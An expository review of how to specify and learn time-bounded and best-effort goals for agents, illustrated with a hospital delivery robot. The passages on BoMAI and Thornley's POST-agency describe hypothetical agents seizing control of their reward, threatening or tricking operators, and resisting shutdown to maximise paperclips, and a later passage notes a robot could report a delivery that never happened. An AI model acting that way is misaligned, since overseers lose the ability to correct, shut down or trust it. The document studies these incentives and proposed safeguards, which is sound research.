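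Finally, the state space has to be finite. If the robot serves orders in turn and the queue can be any length, an order with m others ahead of it may have to wait for m deliveries. Every order is eventually served, but no single time limit holds for all values of m.

### Computing the limit and then judging it

One objection to a prompt eventuality is that its unnamed limit may still be a billion years. Even the n − 1 result allows this, because a model with 55 yes-or-no facts can have 2⁵⁵ states, and at one step per second, 2⁵⁵ − 1 steps take more than a billion years. Long waits can also be unavoidable. Kupferman and colleagues describe formulas whose length grows in proportion to m but which force the system to count up to 2ᵐ − 1 before it finishes. In *Prompt Delay*, Klein and Zimmermann (2016) let the controller see some of the environment's moves before choosing its own, and find that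 the smallest possible limit can then be triply exponential in the length of the formula.

The best reply is that an engineer can compute the limit afterwards and let the manager judge it. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2018), in *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics*, distinguish asking whether a limit exists from asking what the best one is. For a single delivery in a closed finite system, the second question is also easy. The states the robot can pass through before reaching the goal contain no loops, so a computer can find the longest path through them. In a model with 2⁵⁵ states, the robot may need at most 400 steps.

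Designing a controller with the smallest possible limit is harder. *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (Tentrup, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2015) reports that the best exact algorithms took triply exponential time and that nobody knew whether this was necessary. It presents an algorithm that takes doubly exponential time and finds a limit at most twice the smallest. The algorithm uses the colours again, trying k = 1, 2, 3, … until some controller satisfies the translated formula with no block longer than k. That controller guarantees a limit of 2k, which the algorithm reports. No controller can guarantee less than k, because a controller with a smaller limit could have used shorter blocks and the search would have stopped earlier. If the algorithm reports 40 minutes, no robot with the same abilities could guarantee less than 20.

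Tentrup and colleagues tried the method on a controller that hands out several resources one at a time. With six resources, two of which it had to grant promptly, they found controllers with the following sizes and limits:

| States in the controller | Reported limit for the two priority resources |
|---|---|
| 6 | 6 steps |
| 8 | 4 steps |
| 12 | 2 steps |

The smallest controller takes the resources in turn. If the resources were visits to six wards, a 12-state controller could follow the rota 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 5, 1, 2, 6, so that wards 1 and 2 never wait more than two steps. But each of the other wards would wait up to 11 steps, instead of 5 when the wards take turns. The specification allows this because it only requires that those wards get a visit eventually.

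The trade-off between memory and waiting time can be much steeper. Tentrup and colleagues construct specifications that a controller can satisfy either with a single state and an exponentially long wait, or with no wait and a doubly exponential number of states. Their tool handled only small cases. With nine or more resources, even the underlying LTL tool did not finish within 100 minutes.

Computing the limit answers the objection for an existing robot, but a prompt eventuality is still too weak as an instruction, because a robot that takes exactly a year over every delivery satisfies it. The requirement is more useful as a test, because if no limit exists, no deadline can hold for every delivery, even if every parcel eventually arrives. To get a fast robot, the manager has to ask for the smallest limit achievable without using too much memory or delaying other wards too much, or use the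 computed limit to set a deadline.

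## Asking for success by a stated deadline

The manager can also choose the time limit and require each parcel to reach the ward within ten minutes of the order. Anyone watching the ward can then tell after ten minutes whether the robot has succeeded. The nurses can plan around the delivery, and a robot that delivers the parcel a month late clearly fails. If the parcel contains blood that will spoil, the time limit is part of the goal.

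Less obviously, a deadline lets a robot learn the task by trial and error with a guarantee that is unavailable when the task only has to be done "eventually", and it changes which plans are worth making.

### Attaching a time interval to "eventually"

Metric temporal logic adds a time interval to the operators □ and ◇. Signal temporal logic does the same for measured quantities, so its basic statements are inequalities such as "the robot is at most 2 metres from the ward". Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, define the timed operators as follows:

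- ◇[a,b] P is true at time t if P holds at least once between t + a and t + b;
- □[a,b] P is true at time t if P holds at every moment from t + a to t + b.

The manager's standing order becomes □(ordered → ◇[0,10] delivered), with time in minutes, which means that every order must be delivered within 10 minutes. With the interval [0,∞), the timed operators are equivalent to the untimed ones, as Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) note in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*.

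The lower end of the interval is easy to misread. Suppose the ward needs five minutes to clear a shelf, and the manager writes ◇[5,10] delivered. If "delivered" means that the parcel is at the ward, a robot that drops it off after two minutes satisfies the formula, because the parcel is still there at minute five. To prevent early deliveries, the manager has to add that the parcel is not at the ward before minute five.

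Metric temporal logic also allows intervals that contain a single moment, such as [10,10] for "exactly ten minutes from now". There is no limit on how many changes a monitor may have to store to check what was true exactly ten minutes ago. A restricted version, metric interval temporal logic, excludes such intervals, which makes it possible to solve some problems that no algorithm can solve for the full logic.

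Yüksel and colleagues define the horizon of a formula as the number of future samples needed to determine whether it is true. If the robot records its state once a minute, ◇[0,10] delivered has a horizon of ten minutes. An order for an eight-hour shift, □[0,480](ordered → ◇[0,10] delivered), has a horizon of 490 minutes. The standing order has no finite horizon, even though every delivery in it has a deadline, because the outer □ covers all future orders.

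Signal temporal logic can also score how well a run satisfies a formula. If the score for being at the ward is 2 minus the robot's distance from it in metres, the score for getting there within ten minutes is the highest value the robot reaches in that time. A robot that gets no closer than 5 metres scores −3, and one that stops half a metre away scores 1.5, whether it arrives in the first minute or the tenth. Bozkurt and colleagues train agents to maximise the probability of satisfying the specification instead of the average score, because an agent could raise its average by scoring very well on a few runs and failing on many others.

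### Exact and flexible deadlines

*Optimal by Design* (Elrakaiby, Spoletini and Nuseibeh, 2020) presents a requirements language called OBD, illustrated with a robot that serves tables in a restaurant. The language has two kinds of deadline for achieving something. With a flexible deadline, the robot must reach a table *within* 4 time units of the customer's request to order. With an exact deadline, it must be in the kitchen 4 time units *after* the message that the food is ready. A robot that visits the kitchen after 2 time units and leaves before the fourth misses the exact deadline.

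OBD also distinguishes strict from best-effort compliance for conditions that the robot has to maintain for a limited period, such as staying in the dining room. Strict compliance requires the condition to hold throughout the period, whereas best-effort compliance tolerates interruptions. The hospital manager might want strict compliance for keeping blood cold during a trip and best-effort compliance for keeping the corridor clear. Deadlines for achieving something have no such setting, because the robot either meets the deadline or misses it.

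The robot needs to know how much time is left to act on a deadline, so OBD adds a countdown to the state. When a customer asks to order, the countdown starts at 4 and falls by one each time unit. The robot earns a reward, say 100 points, if it reaches the table while the countdown is running. Actions can deduct points, so the robot weighs each deadline against the effort and its other rewards, and may choose to miss it. If two tables call at once and the robot can reach only one in time, it will miss the less valuable deadline. A manager who wants a deadline to be absolute has to express it as a constraint instead of a reward.

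### Which goals an agent can learn with a guarantee

Suppose nobody has a model of the building, and the robot has to learn from trials. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked when such a robot can offer a guarantee. They used a standard criterion called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). For any chosen error margin ε and failure probability δ, there must be a number of trials N after which the robot produces, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose probability of success is within ε of the best possible. N may grow at most polynomially with the numbers of states and actions and the precision demanded. It must not depend on the building's transition probabilities, because the robot doesn't know them.

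They prove that a goal in linear temporal logic is learnable in this sense if and only if it has a finite horizon, meaning that for some number H, the first H steps of every run determine whether the run satisfies the goal. "Deliver within ten steps" has a finite horizon, unlike "eventually deliver".

The proof compares two environments that a robot can hardly tell apart. In a hospital version, the robot stands on a landing with a left and a right button. A press usually does nothing, but with a small probability p a lift comes and takes the robot away:

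- In building 1, the left button's lift goes to the ward, and the right button's lift goes to a basement with no way out.
- In building 2, the two destinations are swapped.

In both buildings, a robot that keeps pressing the correct button reaches the ward with probability 1. But it has to find out which button is correct:

1. The probability that N trial presses all do nothing is (1 − p)ᴺ.
2. In that case the robot has seen exactly the same thing in both buildings, so it has no basis for choosing different policies.
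3. Any policy that keeps pressing until a lift comes succeeds in building 2 exactly when the same presses would have failed in building 1. Its two probabilities of success therefore add up to 1, and they cannot both be close to 1.
4. In at least one building, the robot therefore picks a bad policy at least half the time when it has seen nothing.
5. To keep the probability of failure at or below δ, the robot needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, which means N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

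For δ = 0.1, the robot needs at least 161 presses if p is 1 in 100, 1,609 if it is 1 in 1,000 and about 1.6 million if it is 1 in a million. The problem has only three places and two buttons in every case, so its size doesn't indicate how many presses the robot needs. For any N the designer chooses, some value of p makes N too small.

A deadline solves this by making very rare events unimportant. Suppose the robot has only ten presses in which to reach the ward. The correct button then succeeds with probability at most 10p. If the manager accepts an error margin of 0.05 and p is below 0.005, either button is good enough. If p is at least 0.005, a robot that makes 322 trial presses and tosses a coin if nothing happens will choose the wrong button less than 10% of the time. So 322 presses are enough for every value of p. Yang and colleagues translate finite-horizon goals into rewards over a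 fixed number of steps, a problem for which a suitable learning algorithm already existed.

The same two buildings show that "never enter the basement" is not learnable either. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every goal without a finite horizon. For any such goal, there is a pattern of behaviour that would lead to one result, success or failure, if repeated for ever, but the agent can stop after any finite number of repetitions and still get the opposite result. They replace the robot's wait for a lift with this pattern, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

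The manager's ten-minute deadline turns each delivery into a safety property, but the theorem requires a finite horizon for the *whole* goal. The goal □(ordered → ◇[0,10] delivered) is still not learnable with a PAC guarantee, because the robot might make its first mistake in any future year. The eight-hour version is learnable because its horizon is finite.

Yang and colleagues also tested several existing learning algorithms. In one test case, the two-button environment, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001. Each algorithm usually found a near-optimal policy given enough samples, but needed many more as p fell. This fits the theorem, which concerns guarantees that hold in every environment. A robot in a hospital with reliable lifts may well learn "eventually deliver" within an afternoon, but it cannot certify that it has done so.

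### What later work recovers

The theorem leaves room for weaker guarantees and for designers who know something about the environment. Yang and colleagues and Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, review several approaches of this kind:

| What the designer knows or accepts | What the learner can guarantee for "eventually" |
|---|---|
| The smallest nonzero transition probability | A near-optimal policy with high confidence after finitely many trials |
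| How long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour | The same, with a number of trials that depends on this time |
| A fixed time budget and no other knowledge | A policy and an error margin, which may be too wide to be of any use |
| Unlimited trials and no other knowledge | Convergence to the best possible probability of success |

In the two-button example, a robot that knows p is at least 0.01 can stop after 161 presses. But a manager without a model of the building is unlikely to know the probability of its rarest event.

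Palasamudram and colleagues strengthen the guarantee in the last row. They study reachability, the goal of eventually entering some target state, and let the learner guess the missing probability. The algorithm runs in stages. At stage k it assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and looks for a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, allowing itself a 1/2ᵏ probability of failure. The proof has three parts:

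1. The guess is eventually low enough. If the true value is 0.001, this happens at stage 10, where the guess is 1/1,024. From then on, each stage has a valid PAC guarantee.
2. The learner only considers policies that choose one fixed action in each state, and there are finitely many of these. If the best succeeds with probability 0.95 and the next best with 0.93, then once the error margin is below 0.02, any policy within the margin must be a best one.
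3. The failure probabilities ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … have a finite sum. With probability 1, only finitely many stages fail.

After some stage, therefore, the algorithm produces only optimal policies. This is stronger than the earlier result of Le and colleagues (2024), who showed only that the probability of success converges. However, the algorithm requires known states and actions and a simulator that it can reset.

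The result is compatible with the earlier theorem because the learner never detects that it has passed the decisive stage, which depends on the unknown probabilities and appears only in the proof. Palasamudram and colleagues report that optimal policies emerged quickly on standard benchmarks, but the manager still can't tell when to end the training. With a deadline, the designer can calculate a sufficient number of trials in advance.

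### Discounting as a soft deadline

Most reinforcement learning uses a gentler kind of time pressure. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γᵏ of its full value. With γ = 0.99:

| Steps until the reward | Share of its value that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

A robot with this discount factor gains almost nothing from a delivery 500 steps away, although there is no cutoff after which deliveries stop counting. It also has a reason to start now, since every step of delay reduces the remaining value by 1%. The discount affects the robot's choices in the same way as a 1% chance, at every step, that somebody cancels the order.

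Discounting makes learning easier for much the same reason a deadline does. If the probability of a lift is 1 in 10,000 per press, even the correct button has a value of only about 0.01 at γ = 0.99, so choosing the wrong button reduces the expected discounted reward only slightly. Agents can learn discounted rewards with PAC guarantees, and Yang and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of several discounted variants of temporal logic.

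However, a discounted goal differs from eventual success. Suppose the robot can take a ramp that always gets it to the ward in 100 steps, or a goods lift that gets it there in one step half the time and otherwise destroys the parcel. At γ = 0.99 the ramp is worth 0.37 and the lift 0.495, so the robot takes the lift and risks the parcel. It would choose the ramp only if the ramp took 69 steps or fewer. Raising γ to 0.999 fixes this case, but the robot would still choose the lift if the ramp took 1,000 steps. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a proof by Alur and colleagues that no translation from reachability to discounted reward preserves the best policies, or even near-best ones, when the environment is unknown.

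The limit set by γ is also easy to change by accident because it depends on the length of a step, while a deadline such as "within ten minutes" does not. At one decision per second, γ = 0.99 halves the value of a delivery in just over a minute. If an engineer upgrades the robot to ten decisions per second and leaves γ alone, the value halves in seven seconds.

### What a time limit does to an agent's incentives

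Suppose the robot could spend three days getting itself a master key to every lift. The key may be worth the effort if the manager judges the robot by a year of deliveries, but not if only the next ten minutes count. A time limit on what an agent values can therefore remove the agent's reason to pursue long-term plans, including ones that people would find alarming.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, build a safety argument on this. They worry that a very capable agent that maximises its reward over its whole lifetime would do best by taking control of the source of the reward and stopping people from interfering. Their proposed agent, BoMAI, works in episodes and values only the reward in the current one. Its computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives the rewards.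 Opening the door ends the episode. The basic argument has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to increase its reward in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room.
3. By then the episode is over and the operator has given all its rewards.
4. BoMAI therefore gains nothing by influencing the outside world.

The time limit is not enough by itself. Without the sealed room, an agent might find a way to seize control of its rewards before the episode ended. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), in restating the argument, stresses that the agent must also *believe* that outside events are useless to it. BoMAI learns its model of the world from experience, and it might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory,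 past experience fits this belief as well as the correct one. BoMAI could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that later alters the memory.

Cohen and colleagues respond by giving BoMAI a bias towards world-models that use little memory during an episode. A model that tracks only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks how the outside world reacts. Their theorem then needs several assumptions:

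- The true environment is among the models that BoMAI considers.
- Every sufficiently accurate model in which outside events could affect the current episode's reward needs more memory than the true model.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

Under these assumptions, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as the designers strengthen the bias. The theorem gives no date for this, and Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons to expect good behaviour earlier. To support the memory assumption, they point out that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, but this is weak evidence for a claim about every accurate but dangerous model. BoMAI also needs far too much computation to run, since it has to simulate the whole world many times.

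The BoMAI paper also considers a problem created by the time limit itself. An agent that doesn't care what happens after the episode could threaten the operator with damage outside unless he gives it a high reward. The paper's reply is that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves the room. Much less of this argument applies to a hospital robot, which doesn't work in a sealed room. A ten-minute limit makes the master key pointless, but the robot may still jam a lift door open for nine minutes.

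### Preferences about how long the agent runs

A deadline also leaves the robot with a reason to avoid being switched off early, because it will miss the delivery if a technician shuts it down at minute five. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to remove this reason without shortening the agent's plans, by training agents to have preferences between possible lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

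Thornley's example is an agent that only wants paperclips and can either allow or resist a shutdown:

| | Shut down early | Shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

Resisting shutdown loses the agent one paperclip at the start but makes a long life much more likely, so an agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists. Thornley's agent instead compares lives of the same length. Allowing shutdown yields more paperclips whether the life is short (1 against 0) or long (3 against 2), so this agent allows it.

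For most people this would be poor reasoning. Someone who pays a shady character ten dollars to protect a parked car is ten dollars worse off whether or not the windscreen gets smashed, but paying still makes sense if it makes a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley answers that the driver prefers an intact windscreen to a broken one, whereas this agent has no preference for the longer life.

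The conclusion also requires that the agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them, just as someone with no favourite ice cream would not bribe the seller to rig a prize wheel. And resisting must use some of the agent's resources without making it better off for any possible length of life. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resisting takes time and energy, but discusses exceptions. An agent might happen to build its paperclip factory on top of the off button. Or surviving a shutdown attempt might be evidence that the agent is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips later. Resisting then looks better for the long life, and the argument no longer settles whether the agent will resist. Thornley expects that such an agent would put so little effort into resisting that it would rarely succeed. This is plausible for the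 numbers in the example, but it is a prediction about future agents, and the training method has so far worked only in simple ones.

Unlike BoMAI, Thornley's agent can invest. Suppose it tries to increase a user's bank balance and can earn either 1 dollar now, or nothing now and 3 dollars at the next step if it is still running. Under a stronger version of the rule, it adds the result if it stops before the next step to the result if it keeps running, without weighting them by probability. Earning now gives 1 + 1 = 2 and investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. A manager could combine the two ideas by training a robot that tries to meet its deadlines however long it runs, but won't give anything up to run longer.

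### Late, rushed and impossible deliveries

Under a strict ten-minute deadline, a parcel that arrives in nine minutes and 59 seconds counts as a complete success, and one that arrives two seconds later counts as a failure. Such a sharp limit may be justified for blood that spoils. For spare linen, the manager can use several rewards, as OBD allows, such as 100 points for delivery within ten minutes and another 50 for delivery within twenty. A parcel that arrives in eight minutes then earns 150 points, and one that arrives in fifteen earns 50.

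This also answers the complaint that a robot has no reason to deliver once it has missed the deadline. Under the ten-minute requirement alone, a robot still carrying the parcel after eleven minutes does no worse by leaving it in the corridor than by delivering it. Adding a second deadline in plain logic does not help, because "within ten minutes and within twenty minutes" means the same as "within ten minutes", which the late robot has already violated. The second deadline must carry its own reward or apply only after the robot misses the first. The problem is worse for the standing order, because one late parcel in January violates □(ordered → ◇[0,10] delivered) permanently. OBD avoids this by starting a new countdown for each order.

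Deadlines can also make a robot rush. With one minute left, a robot rewarded only for punctuality will take a corner too fast if this improves its chances of arriving on time. Making the reward drop less abruptly at the deadline reduces this incentive but does not remove it, and the gamble with the goods lift shows that discounting can encourage haste too. The manager needs separate limits on speed and distance from people that no reward can outweigh. In one of Yüksel and colleagues' examples, a car must always obey the speed limit and keep its distance from other cars, but is rewarded for arriving quickly. Their system corrects the learning agent's actions whenever they would break such a constraint, even during training.

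But a speed limit and a short deadline may be impossible to satisfy together. Yüksel and colleagues treat timed tasks as constraints too, so they check in advance that there is enough time. Suppose the robot has to bring a parcel to a nurse who is 120 metres away and may be walking further off at up to 0.2 metres per second. The robot's top speed is 1 metre per second, but bumps and crowds can slow it by 0.2. If the deadline is ten minutes away, the nurse could end up 240 metres from where the robot is now. At 0.8 metres per second, the robot needs five minutes to cover that distance, so it has five to spare. By the same calculation, any deadline under 200 seconds is too short to guarantee, though the robot might still meet it if the nurse stands still.

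The check assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction and that the lift works. If the lift breaks, the ten-minute limit can be too strong however fast the robot is. The manager can set a longer deadline or use OBD's "unless" clause to cancel the requirement when the lift fails. Cancelling it makes the specification satisfiable again but leaves the robot with no instructions for parcels waiting when the lift breaks down.

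## Asking for the best attempt instead of success

The manager could instead ask the robot to do its best. The robot would then still have instructions when the lift is broken, and it could fail to deliver without violating its specification. The hard part is defining "best" so that some policy always qualifies but giving up does not.

*Goal specification in presence of non-deterministic actions* (Baral and Zhao, 2004) explores the problem using an example with five states and seven policies. An action is non-deterministic if it can have more than one outcome, like calling a lift that may or may not come.

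### Five places and seven policies

In a hospital version of the example, the robot starts in the pharmacy with a parcel for the ward. The building also has a main lobby, a side lobby and a cellar with no way out. The robot can stay where it is in any of these places, and it has some other options:

- In the pharmacy, it can take a corridor whose automatic doors let it into either the main lobby or the side lobby, or it can take a ramp to the cellar.
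- In the main lobby, it can take the new lift, which always goes to the ward, or the old lift, which goes to the ward or the cellar. It can also call the busy lift, which either takes it to the ward or doesn't come.
- In the side lobby, it can take the goods lift, which goes to the ward or the cellar, or a ramp to the cellar.

| Policy | In the pharmacy | In the main lobby | In the side lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
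| 1 | corridor | new lift | goods lift |
| 2 | corridor | old lift | goods lift |
| 3 | ramp | stay | stay |
| 4 | corridor | new lift | ramp |
| 5 | corridor | old lift | ramp |
| 6 | corridor | busy lift | goods lift |
| 7 | corridor | busy lift | ramp |

Policy 3 gives up at once. Baral and Zhao consider policy 1 the best attempt because it takes the reliable lift where it can and risks the goods lift only where it has no better option. They also prefer policy 6 to policy 2, since a robot waiting for the busy lift may still deliver, whereas the old lift may strand it in the cellar.

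### Operators tied to the robot's own policy

Let P mean "the parcel is at the ward". Branching-time temporal logic adds two operators to □ and ◇: E, "on at least one run", and A, "on every run". In the standard logic, CTL*, both range over all the runs that the building allows, whatever the robot decides to do. This makes the two obvious ways of writing the goal unsuitable:

- E◇P is too weak. The building allows a run through the main lobby and the new lift to the ward, so E◇P is true in the pharmacy even if the robot follows policy 3 and drives into the cellar.
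- A◇P is too strong. Even in the main lobby, where the new lift would guarantee delivery, the building also allows runs in which the robot takes the old lift to the cellar or never moves.

Baral and Zhao therefore add the operators Eπ and Aπ, which range only over runs that can occur while the robot follows its policy π. From the pharmacy, Eπ◇P is true for every policy except policy 3. Aπ◇P is true for none of them, because the corridor may lead to the side lobby, where nothing guarantees delivery.

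Eπ◇P still accepts policy 4, which drives into the cellar if the doors let it into the side lobby. To exclude this, Baral and Zhao use the old and new operators together:

Aπ□(E◇P → Eπ◇P)

This means that if the ward is still reachable from a place where the robot's policy may take it, the policy must leave some chance of reaching the ward from there. Policies 1, 2 and 6 satisfy the formula. Policies 4, 5 and 7 violate it in the side lobby, where they do not use the goods lift, and policy 3 violates it in the pharmacy. Ending up in the cellar after taking the goods lift does not violate the formula, since E◇P is false there.

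P should be a fact that stays true once it becomes true. If P meant "the robot is at the ward", a robot that delivered its parcel, then went back to its charger and stayed there would violate the formula, because it could return to the ward but never does.

Dal Lago, Pistore and Traverso proposed a goal called TryReach in 2002, also meant to capture doing one's best. Baral and Zhao translate it as Aπ□Eπ◇P, which requires the policy to leave a chance of delivery everywhere, including places from which delivery is impossible. No policy satisfies TryReach from the pharmacy, because any attempt may lead to the side lobby, where the robot must either risk the cellar or give up. TryReach is therefore too strong for this building. But it is more discriminating in the main lobby, where it allows the new lift and the busy lift but not the old one, while Baral and Zhao's own formula allows all three.

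Baral and Zhao's formula is therefore satisfiable but too weak, since policies 2 and 6 satisfy it as well as policy 1. They ask in their introduction how to write a goal that accepts policy 1 and rejects policy 2, but none of the reachability goals they list does this from the pharmacy. Such a goal would have to compare the robot's policy with the alternatives and require it to guarantee delivery wherever *some* policy does.

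### Best effort as an undominated strategy

*Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) defines the best attempt by comparing strategies, which are policies that can take into account everything that has happened so far. The environment has strategies too, such as one that sends the robot to the side lobby and the goods lift to the ward. One robot strategy strictly dominates another if it succeeds against every environment strategy that the other succeeds against, and at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it.

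For example, policy 1 strictly dominates policy 4. If the doors let the robot into the main lobby, it takes the new lift and succeeds under either policy. If it ends up in the side lobby, policy 4 always fails, but policy 1 succeeds whenever the goods lift goes to the ward.

Aminof and colleagues also give a test that does not require comparing strategies in pairs. After any history of events, a strategy has one of three values:

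- *winning* if it succeeds whatever the environment does next;
- *losing* if it fails whatever the environment does next;
- *pending* if the outcome depends on the environment.

A strategy is best-effort if and only if, after every history it can produce, its value is the highest that any strategy could have at that point. Applied to the seven policies, the test gives these values:

| Policy | Pharmacy | Main lobby | Side lobby |
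|---|---|---|---|
| *Best possible value* | *pending* | *winning* | *pending* |
| 1 | pending | winning | pending |
| 2 | pending | pending | pending |
| 3 | losing | not visited | not visited |
| 4 | pending | winning | losing |
| 5 | pending | pending | losing |
| 6 | pending | pending | pending |
| 7 | pending | pending | losing |

Only policy 1 has the best possible value everywhere. Policy 6 fails the test because the busy lift might never come. If the manager adds the fairness assumption that a robot that keeps calling the busy lift eventually gets it, policy 6 becomes winning in the main lobby and is then best-effort too.

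A best-effort strategy always exists. The algorithm that Aminof and colleagues use to find one is easy to follow in this building:

1. Work backwards from the ward to find the places where the robot can force delivery. The main lobby is one, because the new lift has only one outcome. The pharmacy is not, because the corridor may lead to the side lobby.
2. Find the remaining places from which the robot can deliver if the environment cooperates. These are the pharmacy and the side lobby.
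3. Use a strategy that forces delivery wherever one exists. Elsewhere, follow a route that works if the environment cooperates. In the cellar, do anything.

The result is policy 1, which is pending in the pharmacy but becomes winning if the doors let the robot into the main lobby. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) points out that if the environment's cooperation makes it possible to guarantee the goal, a best-effort strategy then guarantees it. If the robot can guarantee success from the start, the best-effort strategies are exactly the ones that do.

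The 2021 paper's full title ends with "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up". Ordinary synthesis looks for a strategy that guarantees the goal and returns nothing if there isn't one. This problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. Aminof and colleagues prove that best-effort synthesis, which always returns a usable strategy, is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so its worst-case complexity is no higher. A more direct formulation had suggested a quadruply exponential upper bound. Translating the goal into an automaton is the computationally demanding step. For goals about finite runs, the remaining steps take time proportional to the automaton's size.

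### What a best-effort strategy may still do

Since ◇P sets no time limit, a robot that waits in the pharmacy for a month and then follows policy 1 is also making a best effort. Adding a deadline helps only until it passes, because every strategy loses after that.

Two best-effort strategies can also differ greatly in how often they succeed. Suppose the robot has time to try only one of two lifts. The east lift works 99 days in 100 and the west lift one day in 100, but on some days only the west lift works. Neither choice dominates the other, so both are best-effort. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) describes a stricter notion, the dominant strategy, which does at least as well as every other strategy against every environment. The robot has no dominant strategy here. Aminof and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation their assumption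 that the designer knows what the environment can do but not how likely each behaviour is.

The designer can add assumptions about the environment, but has to put them in the right place. Aminof and colleagues illustrate this with C-3PO, the *Star Wars* robot, who is forced to load boxes at a space port and can load 30 kilograms per time step. The port dismantles him if he stops loading while boxes are waiting, or if boxes remain when the ship leaves. If he sees Luke Skywalker, he will be rescued two steps later. C-3PO cannot guarantee his survival, but his best attempt is to keep loading.

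The designer could instead ask for the best attempt at "*if* the port follows these rules, I survive until my rescue". This statement is also true if the port breaks its rules. One possible port starts with 40 kilograms of boxes. If C-3PO loads nothing, it breaks its rules and leaves him alone. If he loads anything, it announces that the ship is leaving and dismantles him. Only idleness makes the statement true against this port, so no strategy that starts by loading dominates every strategy that starts by doing nothing. A best-effort strategy for the conditional goal can therefore begin with idleness, which gets C-3PO dismantled in any port that keeps its rules. To avoid this, the designer should use the assumption that the port follows its rules to restrict the environments in which strategies are compared, instead of making it part of the goal.

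### Verifying that the agent tries

Best-effort synthesis relies on a model of what the environment can do. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) argue that nobody can have a precise model of the real world, so engineers should verify an agent's choices instead of their effects. In the systems they consider, a program makes the high-level decisions and leaves the details to a conventional control system, such as an autopilot. The program explicitly stores its beliefs, goals and intentions (the goals it is actively pursuing). A model checker explores how the program behaves under every combination of incoming information, to establish that it always tries to achieve its goals as far as its beliefs and abilities allow. The checker also looks for cases where the program chooses something it believes will turn out badly.

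Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, express the change in formulas. With B for "the agent believes that":

- the safety requirement □¬bad becomes □B¬bad;
- the liveness requirement ◇good becomes ◇B good.

Fisher and colleagues give the example of a robot searching for survivors after an earthquake. They verify that the robot believes it can leave an area only if it believes that it has found somebody or that the area is empty. Its sensors may miss a person under the rubble, but Fisher and colleagues do not count this as an error in the robot's decisions.

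Another example is a satellite that should stay on a given path. Nobody can prove that it always will, because a broken fuel line may push it off. But Fisher and colleagues can verify that if the satellite believes it has left the path, it forms an intention to return. They also found several bugs through failed attempts to prove that the satellite would always get back under suitable conditions, including one that could make it try to move to two places at once.

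An obvious objection is that beliefs can be false. A robot that mistakes the cellar for the ward satisfies ◇B delivered, although the parcel never arrives. Fisher and colleagues reply that engineers should analyse the accuracy of the agent's beliefs separately, along with the control system and the environment. The results can then be combined:

1. The model checker shows that the robot eventually believes it has delivered the parcel.
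2. Tests of the sensors show that the robot believes this only when it is true.
3. Therefore the robot eventually delivers the parcel.

They also compare the agent to a person. People generally accept that someone acted safely if they competently used all the information they had and chose the safest option they could see. Separating choices from beliefs lets an investigator distinguish a robot that caused an accident because of a wrong belief from one that knew of the danger and acted anyway.

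This is a good way to divide the work, but much of the difficulty remains in step 2, which the 2013 article does not attempt. The new formula is safer to use as a test of a robot than as an instruction to it. If a robot chose its actions only to make ◇B delivered true, it could stop checking the sign on the ward door and then report a delivery that never happened. The method also needs a program whose beliefs and intentions an engineer can inspect, and Fisher and colleagues note that the reasons for a neural network's actions are often opaque.

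### When an agent that is trying may stop

In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed an answer to how long an agent must keep trying. An agent with a persistent goal P believes that P is false now and wants it to be true later. It keeps this goal until it believes either that P is true or that P will never be true. They also allow a goal to depend on a reason, so the robot can drop the delivery if it learns that the nurse no longer needs the parcel.

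Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three kinds of commitment in 1991:

- A *blindly* committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded.
- A *single-minded* agent also gives up if it no longer believes that success is possible.
- An *open-minded* agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded or no longer has the goal.

A blindly committed robot in the cellar keeps trying to deliver for ever, while a single-minded one stops once it realises where it is. If a nurse cancels the order while the robot is still in the main lobby, an open-minded robot can stop, but a single-minded one carries on because delivery is still possible.

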